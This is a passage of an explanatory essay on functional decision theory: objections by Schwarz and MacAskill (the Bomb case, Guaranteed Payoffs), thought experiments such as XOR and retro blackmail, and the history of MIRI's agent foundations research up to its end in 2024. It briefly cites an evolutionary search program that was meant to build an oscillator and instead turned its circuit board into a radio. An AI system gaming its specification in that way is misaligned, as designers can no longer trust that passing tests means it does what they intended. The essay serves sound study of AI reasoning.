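In every column, both cities have a higher payoff than Olympus. A CDT agent treats the column as fixed, so it never climbs Olympus and dies in one of the cities with a payoff of 0. An FDT agent knows that Death will be wherever it goes, so it compares payoffs of 0, 0 and 500 and climbs. Soares and Levinstein say that every standard version of CDT gives the wrong answer here. EDT gives the right answer, but they reject it because an EDT agent pays the termite blackmailer.

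They consider the Olympus case better evidence than Newcomb's problem, on which they admit that intuitions are too divided to count either way. Yet in both cases, an option that is worse in every column of the payoff table goes with the best result. Anyone who takes both boxes because taking one is worse in every column can stay off the mountain for the same reason. The Olympus case may persuade people who are undecided, but it gives a committed causal decision theorist no new reason to switch.

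It is unclear whether Levinstein himself accepts FDT. An undated University of Illinois profile, *Ben Levinstein*, describes him as a proponent "on some days". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) defend FDT against the charge that it tells people to manage the news, as EDT does, but they leave its other "merits or demerits" open. In June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, then corrected it to say, without giving a source, that Levinstein does not hold the theory. The blogger put the number of academic decision theorists who do at "literally zero", which is one critic's impression rather than a survey result.

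### Does FDT give definite advice?

Soares and Levinstein concede that FDT needs a full theory of what follows from supposing that a fixed function gives a different output, and that nobody has one. Schwarz doubts that such a theory exists. Mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, for example when they suppose that there is a largest prime and derive an absurdity. But in that kind of reasoning, everything follows from a falsehood. If FDT in fact outputs "one box", then supposing that it outputs "two boxes" implies both that box B is empty and that it holds a million dollars.

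Schwarz also asks what the agent should hold fixed when it imagines giving a different output in one problem. If its outputs in other problems may change too, it could choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with unproved conjectures explains how an agent can entertain the supposition, but it doesn't provide a rule for reasoning from it. A mathematician exploring a conjecture keeps every known theorem and follows the proofs, whereas an FDT agent has to decide which facts would change along with its output, such as a predictor's guess, and which would not, such as its genes.

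Schwarz suggests a supposition that is at least possible: "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." Bentham's Bulldog considers a similar repair, in which the agent asks how well off it would expect to be on learning that its algorithm outputs A. He points out that this brings back a problem with EDT. If a gene inclines people to take one box, and a predictor fills box B for anyone who has the gene, then learning that one's algorithm takes one box is evidence that one has the gene and that box B is full. An agent following the repaired theory would take one box for that reason, which FDT was supposed to rule out.

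In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) questions whether there is a fact about when two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. The foreign machine may work out each sum and then display its negative, or a minus sign may mean "positive" in that country, in which case the two machines do the same thing in different notation. Nothing in the circuits settles which description is right. If a predictor's simulation in Newcomb's problem is open to the same two readings, an FDT agent should take one box on one reading and two on the other. A looser test, on which two processes match if some translation turns one into the other, risks matching far too many processes. Part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm, and the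 agent would then have to imagine the economy changing with its choice.

A predictor can also beat chance without modelling the agent. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, she can ask people where they come from. Defenders of FDT accept that an agent should take both boxes in that case, because its choice does not affect its nationality. MacAskill replies that the theory then loses much of its original appeal, since the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. He also thinks it implausible that the right choice would flip at some exact point as a predictor gradually becomes more sophisticated. This second objection is weak, because a traveller comparing two hotels will also switch at some exact price, which few would call irrational.

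In July 2026 a defender of the theory proposed a version called "pragmatic FDT", which does without impossible worlds and without a general definition of sameness. The agent decides in four steps:

1. It works out what a CDT agent would do and how much it would expect to gain.
2. It looks for processes elsewhere in the world that correspond to its own decision-making, perhaps after some relabelling.
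3. For each candidate it finds the best rule of conduct, on the assumption that the other process will follow the same rule, and weights the result by the probability that the correspondence is real.
4. It adopts the best such rule if that beats the CDT option, and otherwise acts as a CDT agent.

The tests for a correspondence are ordinary ones, such as comparing code, giving both processes many inputs to look for one where their outputs differ, or running randomised trials of a predictor's record. The two calculators pass once someone swaps the signs. The American economy does not count because nobody has found a correspondence there that an agent could use. An agent therefore takes one box if the predictor simulates it, but two if the predictor tests for nationality or a gene.

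This answers the complaint that FDT never gives advice, but it makes the advice depend on how good the agent is at finding correspondences. Its author accepts that two agents in the same position may therefore rightly choose differently. He also avoids contradictions by limiting how far the agent reasons, but this does not answer Schwarz's question about impossible suppositions.

### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case in which he thinks FDT's advice is clear and terrible. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes Left will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions, and she left a note saying she predicted Right. The agent is the last person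 in the universe and will never face another prediction, so its choice cannot help it later.

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left, because if its function outputs "Left", the simulation almost certainly did too, in which case there is no bomb.

An agent that always takes Left dies in one case in 10²⁴, while an agent that always takes Right loses $100 every time. Left is therefore the better policy on average unless the agent would pay more than $10²⁶ to avoid this death. For someone who values their life at $10 million, the average loss from always taking Left is $10⁻¹⁷. Once the agent has seen the bomb, however, taking Left means dying and taking Right means losing $100.

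MacAskill holds that any plausible theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that knows for certain what each option will bring should choose the one with the highest payoff. Several readers replied that this would also forbid the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker from paying the driver, since the traveller is already safe in the city when the payment is due. People who think the traveller should pay therefore cannot accept the principle as it stands.

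Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, compared MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor and decides it was a bad bet. Another commenter, who worked at MIRI, compared it to calling people fools for boarding a plane that crashed. In both comparisons, the person chooses before knowing the outcome, whereas the agent in Bomb chooses afterwards. The comparisons therefore support adopting the policy, but they don't show that the agent should still carry it out when facing the bomb.

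Demski's more careful claim is that an agent should be judged by its expected utility before it observes anything, calculated from the probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill objected that such an agent would ignore what it learns, so that if it expected to prefer avocado sandwiches and then found that it liked hummus better, it would still order avocado. Demski answered that the best policy by the original probabilities is to order whichever turns out to taste better. That answer is correct, and both sides use the evidence about sandwiches in the same way. They disagree only when what an agent would do after seeing one thing affects what happens when it sees another.

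Soares defends FDT's verdicts in another way in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). He argues that a decision procedure works by making bad outcomes inconsistent with the agent following it. If the predictor were perfect, an agent that would take Left could never face the bomb. But MacAskill's predictor is fallible, so that outcome is only very unlikely, and the agent in his example can already see the bomb.

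MacAskill also does not say what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, it faced a different decision, and an FDT agent can take Left when it sees no bomb and Right when it sees one. The objection therefore works only if the simulation saw the bomb too. Some defenders reply that the agent then cannot tell whether it is the simulation, and that if it is, taking Left harms nobody and saves the real agent $100. This reply helps only if a simulated agent would care about the real one, and a person who cares only about their own survival would not.

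MacAskill prefers to judge acts and dispositions separately, each by its causal effects, a view he calls global CDT. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though a cooperative character is the right one to have. The distinction matches how people talk about promises and threats. FDT's defenders see it as an admission, because an agent that follows the best policy will sometimes have to perform what MacAskill calls the wrong act. Schwarz thinks it "insane" to be ruined rather than pay a blackmailer $1, but he concedes that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

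### Do FDT agents end up better off?

Yudkowsky and Soares give most weight to the claim that FDT agents get more utility. Schwarz replies that this depends on whom one compares. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better. FDT agents do better only if one also counts the blackmail they avoid. He grants that counting this can make sense, since an engineer designing an agent would want to include it, but says that whether FDT agents do better would still depend on the world they live in.

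In another of his cases, Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a good chance that the man would never have been born, and he would much rather exist in misery than not exist. So an FDT agent has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in his place has none and lives well.

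One reader objected that the father must have had the same reason, and his father before him, so no line of FDT agents could have started. Schwarz answered that he had meant only a significant probability that the father's choice matched the son's. A better defence of FDT may be that the happy CDT agent benefits from his father having followed FDT, much as the CDT program won the 2009 prisoner's dilemma contest because its opponents ran TDT. Even so, an agent can sometimes gain by not following FDT when others do, and the claim that FDT agents do best has to allow for that.

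Yudkowsky and Soares limited their claim to "fair" problems, but Schwarz notes that a causal theorist can call Newcomb's problem itself unfair. MacAskill finds several standards of success in their paper, including lifetime utility, average results when a problem repeats, and results in worlds other than the agent's own. Demski's standard is more exact, but CDT's defenders reject it.

Soares and Levinstein themselves set average results aside in Joyce's Murder Lesion case. An assassin has a despot in her sights. Shooting is worth 10 if she hits and −30 if she misses, and holding fire is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, and they all miss. One in ten of the others shoots, and they all hit. Two-thirds of those who shoot therefore have the lesion, and shooters average about −17. In the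 version Soares and Levinstein work out, an FDT agent still shoots whenever its own reasoning is in control, because it calculates the expected value of shooting as 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, which is better than 0. They explain that shooters do worse only because of factors outside the agent's control. Two-boxers give the same explanation for ending up poorer than one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. The two sides disagree about what an agent controls, and comparing winnings cannot settle that disagreement.

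Schwarz also thinks it would be easier to build an agent that resists blackmail and cooperates with its copy by keeping CDT and changing what the agent wants. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. If each clone cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own, she will compare their combined sentences. When the other stays silent, the total is two years if she stays silent too and ten if she confesses. When the other confesses, the total is ten either way. A CDT agent with these preferences therefore has no reason to confess. Similarly, an agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay a blackmailer.

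Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks it practically never arises. His proposal does not show that selfish agents do well by following CDT. He accepts that selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with FDT, but denies that this makes FDT's advice rational.

### Commitment and open problems

Bentham's Bulldog repeated many of these objections in 2026 and emphasized that a decision theory is about which acts are rational, not which dispositions are good to have or how to program an AI. In July another writer suggested that FDT's supporters could accept this distinction and lose little. On this proposal, they have been studying commitment all along. Everyone agrees that an agent should bind itself to refuse blackmail if it can do so beforehand, so it should commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to.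 In this view, what people have called functional or updateless decision theory is the task of working out what that commitment covers.

The proposal keeps FDT's practical advice and drops the claim that taking Left is rational in itself. This makes the advice easier to accept but also weaker, because it gives no reason to take Left to someone who never made the commitment and now faces the bomb. Whether a person could make such a commitment and keep it when that means dying is a question for psychology.

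Wei Dai, whose updateless theory supplied much of FDT, has also come to think that MIRI presented the work wrongly. In Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he writes that MIRI "perhaps mispositioned" FDT as a clear advance. Philosophers might have taken more interest, he suggests, if MIRI had said that this line of thought turns up new problems. He lists several that he believes nobody has solved:

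- UDT has no place for an agent that cares about itself in particular, as people seem to.
- In a population made up mostly of TDT or UDT agents, a few unidentified CDT agents do better than the rest.
- Agents may race to commit themselves first, and it is unclear how to stop them.
- People cannot read their own source code, so it is unclear how they should work out which other agents' choices go with theirs.

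Dai mostly stopped working on decision theory before he had solved them, and he is no longer sure that UDT is even on the right track.

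## What part did decision theory play in MIRI's research, and what became of it?

MIRI studied decision theory because it expected AI systems to become more capable than people, and it doubted that anyone could trust such a system without understanding what a good decision is. Testing would not be enough, because a system that behaves well in tests can later do something its designers never imagined. MIRI's researchers illustrated this with a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, in which an evolutionary search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers.

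### The agent foundations agenda

In 2013 MIRI made mathematical research on ideal reasoning and choice its main focus. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) set out the programme and compared it to the early theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a chess move does not follow necessarily from the position, as a step in a calculation does. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers can use the ideal solution to understand what their shortcuts are meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence before anyone built it.

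Their agenda has six topics. Four of them concern the design of an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has:

- Realistic world-models: how an agent should learn about a world that contains it.
- Decision theory: how to identify the best action available to an agent.
- Logical uncertainty: how to reason about the results of computations one has not run.
- Vingean reflection: how an agent can reason about a successor more intelligent than itself.

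The other two topics are how to keep a system open to correction and how to teach it what people value. Soares and Fallenstein do not rank the six topics, but they think a satisfactory theory of "what if" reasoning probably requires a theory of logical uncertainty, so decision theory probably depended on progress elsewhere in the agenda.

They conceded that decision theory sounds to some people like general AI research, not safety research. They also conceded that causal reasoning, despite its faults, might be good enough to build a system smarter than any human. They saw this as a reason to start early, since developers who could manage without a better theory might never work one out. But it also meant that the theory would help only if it was ready in time and developers chose to use it.

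### Why not use an existing theory?

A companion paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), argues that neither EDT nor CDT describes an ideal that an AI system should approximate. Its main case against EDT is a problem now usually called XOR blackmail (in logic, XOR means "one or the other but not both"). The termite letter in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 paper is a later version of the same problem.

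An AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in. A scandal would cost the AI $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly has found out whether there is one. As with the termite letter, she sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is a scandal or the AI will pay, but not both.

An EDT agent pays, as it does in the termite case, because paying would prove that there is no scandal. The paper's figures show how much this habit costs on average:

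| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays | Message comes, loses $100m | No message, loses $150m | $100.2m |
| Agent that refuses | No message, loses nothing | Message comes, loses $150m | $0.6m |

The paper gives another example against EDT, in which an agent is almost certain to take the worse of two options and would take the better one only if cosmic rays disturbed its hardware. To an EDT agent, taking the better option is then evidence that it is damaged, so it may avoid that option.

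A CDT agent refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, but it defects against a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma and gives in to ordinary blackmail. CDT also treats an agent's act as a single variable, although a computer's act arises from many transistors. It isn't obvious how such a model could represent, for example, an agent that overheats if it thinks for too long.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an intelligent system using CDT would correct only some of these faults in itself. If it expects to be copied tomorrow and then to play the prisoner's dilemma against the copy, it has a reason to change itself today so that it will cooperate, because the change will cause the copy to cooperate too. If the copy already exists, the agent regards the copy's choice as independent of its own and sees no reason to change. It would therefore adopt a rule that takes account of connections formed after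 the change but ignores older ones.

They show the drawback of this with a problem called retro blackmail. A researcher has obtained an agent's original source code, and can release a virus that will cost her and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident the agent will pay. Before she decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it would refuse.

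A CDT agent thinks the blackmailer's prediction depends on its old code, not on what it does now. If the old code leads her to predict refusal, the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself. If the old code leads her to predict payment, the virus will come anyway, and refusing would turn a loss of $100 million into one of $150 million. The agent therefore doesn't rewrite itself, and the blackmailer, having predicted this, blackmails it. If the causal diagram is drawn in one particular way, the agent would even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

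The example assumes a perfect predictor, but the paper notes that an AI's own programmers might predict its behavior fairly well. The example is also more directly relevant to AI design than Newcomb's problem, because it casts doubt on the hope that designers could start with CDT and let the system improve on it.

### Policies and proofs

Soares and Fallenstein recommend two research directions, both taken from Dai's updateless theory. The first is policy selection, in which the agent chooses a complete plan before taking its observations into account. This lets a CDT agent resist ordinary blackmail but not retro blackmail, because it still treats the prediction from its old code as independent of its choice. The agent therefore also needs the second, logical counterfactuals, which are suppositions about what would follow if its algorithm gave a different output.

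The paper's most exact account of these suppositions uses proofs instead of diagrams. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks each of its policies for a proof that the outcome would follow if its algorithm chose that policy. It adopts the first policy for which there is such a proof. In retro blackmail the outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. There is a proof that refusing to pay leads to 0, because the researcher would predict the refusal and leave the agent alone. There is no such proof for paying, so the agent refuses.

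This method can fail when it assesses some other program. Suppose a program always chooses "low", which is worth 1, when it could have chosen "medium" for 2 or "high" for 3. One can prove that the program does not choose "medium". In standard logic anything follows from a falsehood, so one can also prove that choosing "medium" would yield 3, and the method may rate "medium" as the best choice. An agent that applies the method to itself avoids this problem. If it could prove that it would not choose some policy, it would choose that policy, which is a contradiction, so no such proof exists as long as arithmetic is consistent.

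Even then, the method requires unlimited power to search for proofs, and it doesn't handle chance. It can also lose to a less sophisticated opponent. In a game devised by Vladimir Slepnev, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. A person who knows that the agent can predict her writes 9, and the agent's best reply is 1, so the better predictor gets less money. This is one form of the problem of who commits first, which Dai still regarded as unsolved years later.

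Soares and Fallenstein also considered what to do if nobody found a satisfactory theory before advanced AI arrived. Designers might ask the system to work out which decision theory people would have chosen with more time. But the designers would first have to trust the system to make that decision well, and Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that existing theory was good enough even for this.

### Building an agent or understanding one

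MIRI's researchers gave two reasons for studying decision theory. The more obvious one was that a powerful AI should use the right decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein came close to giving this reason when they wrote that giving a system the right preferences is not enough if it evaluates its options badly.

In 2018, Yudkowsky gave the example of a game in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves them both with nothing. An agent that follows a logical decision theory could reliably refuse any offer below $9.99. A CDT agent would treat this refusal as a fixed fact and offer $9.99, and so would any successor it built. Yudkowsky still thought that a first advanced AI could probably use CDT safely if it had a limited task and could not freely modify itself. Michael Cohen objected that a first superintelligence without those limits could prevent any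 rival from appearing, so the weakness would never matter.

Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI, suggested in 2019 that philosophers were unenthusiastic about MIRI's decision theories partly because they were asking a different question from his, which was what theory would have good results if he built an agent that used it. A reader sympathetic to CDT replied that he would not build an AI that always followed CDT either. Under CDT, designers should build whatever will have the best effects, which may be an agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem. On that view, engineers don't need to settle the philosophers' dispute. Retro blackmail weakens this reply when the designer is an AI, but a human designer who has not been predicted in this way can use CDT to choose a better theory for the machine.

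The other reason for the work was to remove confusion about what good reasoning is. Rob Bensinger wrote in *Comment on decision theory* that MIRI studied the subject because puzzles about counterfactuals, updating and coordination revealed "holes or anomalies" in its understanding of reasoning, not to ensure that advanced AI would be "decision-theoretic". Someone who knew no probability theory might still build a machine that reasons about probabilities, using trial and error much as evolution did in producing people. But they would struggle to predict which designs were safe or to find the cause when something went wrong. Soares compared the work to discovering the law of gravity before trying to design a rocket.

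This reason applies even if nobody plans to build a CDT agent, but it makes the benefit harder to check. One machine-learning researcher accepted Bensinger's reasoning but doubted that the research would help with the first powerful AI systems. He pointed out that updateless decision theory was little use for understanding AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Another reader replied that older theories of probability, decisions and games had helped people build such programs. That is a good reason to think theory can matter, but it does not show that this theory would be ready in time.

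### Embedded agency

The 2017 paper on functional decision theory (FDT) did not settle what an agent should compute. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, one participant says the paper presents FDT as a single theory because it was written for philosophers. To people at MIRI, FDT was more like a family of theories.

In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI reorganised the open questions in an illustrated series called *Embedded Agency*. Standard theory treats an agent as standing outside its world and acting on it through fixed channels, like a person playing a video game. A real agent is part of its world and smaller than it, and has to reason about itself as one physical thing among others. Decision theory became one of four problem areas that follow from this, along with building models of the world, trusting successors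 and keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. Newcomb's problem became one case of the more general problem of how an agent can consider an action that its own code rules out.

The difficulty can arise without a predictor. Suppose an agent must turn left or right, and the shop it wants to reach is on the right. If the agent becomes certain that its program will turn left, then the most likely way for it to end up turning right is a hardware fault. A fault might do a lot of harm, so the agent prefers to turn left. The agent may be able to work out in advance that a proof that it turns left would lead it to turn left. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable can also prove the statement. In that case, the agent would prove that it turns left, and so turn left and miss the shop.

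By then MIRI had a theory of logical uncertainty, logical induction, which it had published in 2016, but it did not combine well with updateless decision theory. An updateless agent chooses by its starting beliefs, so those beliefs have to cover everything it might later learn. Logical induction starts with very uninformed beliefs and adds new structure to them as it runs, so its earliest beliefs would be a poor basis for choosing.

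Coordination was no easier. Two agents that can reason about each other's thinking might both cooperate 1% of the time with anyone who follows the same rule, and never with anyone else. Each would then keep to the rule, because if it didn't, the other would never cooperate with it.

### Why MIRI stopped

Agent foundations was no longer MIRI's main focus when *Embedded Agency* appeared. MIRI described 2017 as a transitional year in which it took on projects that relied much more on hands-on programming. It kept most of this new work private because it feared speeding up the development of dangerous AI.

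In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the projects begun in 2017. Soares wrote that they had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as MIRI's main effort. His judgement did not cover agent foundations, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale. In the same announcement, MIRI named two theoretical projects as its most interesting public research of the year: Cartesian Frames, by Garrabrant, and Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel.

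MIRI began to move towards policy and public communication in 2023, and in January 2024 it announced that these would probably take priority over research. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some staff more than they expected, and politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein had written for readers who thought such AI was probably decades away, but in a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that it was nine years away.

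MIRI announced in its *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), published on 14 June, that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". The leadership had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as a separate group with its own funding, but decided against both. In August, Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding.

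In giving these reasons, MIRI did not say that functional decision theory was mistaken or that its open problems no longer mattered. Time was not the only consideration, though, since MIRI kept funding some other alignment research. Bensinger explained that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations "in particular" to keep supporting it, although he thought it was good that the work existed.

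One reader found this puzzling because researchers would need something to do with the extra time if MIRI succeeded in halting AI development, and basic theory seemed a good candidate. Bensinger answered that MIRI remained open to projects that would pay off only after a halt, if they were promising enough. Soares and Yudkowsky also doubted the idea because they thought humanity should find ways to make people smarter before trying to align such systems.

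An adviser to the departing team said in June 2024 that most of its members would probably find an organisation to handle their funding, though they had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda. He had at first opposed the split, but came to think they would do better on their own than inside an institute that had lost hope in their work. Demski mostly stopped looking for funding and went back to research.

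At the end of 2024, MIRI said that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had gone "far too slowly" to prevent disaster. In 2025, Soares and Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as part of the campaign for a halt. Around the end of that year, Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". He said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI, but gave no examples from decision theory.
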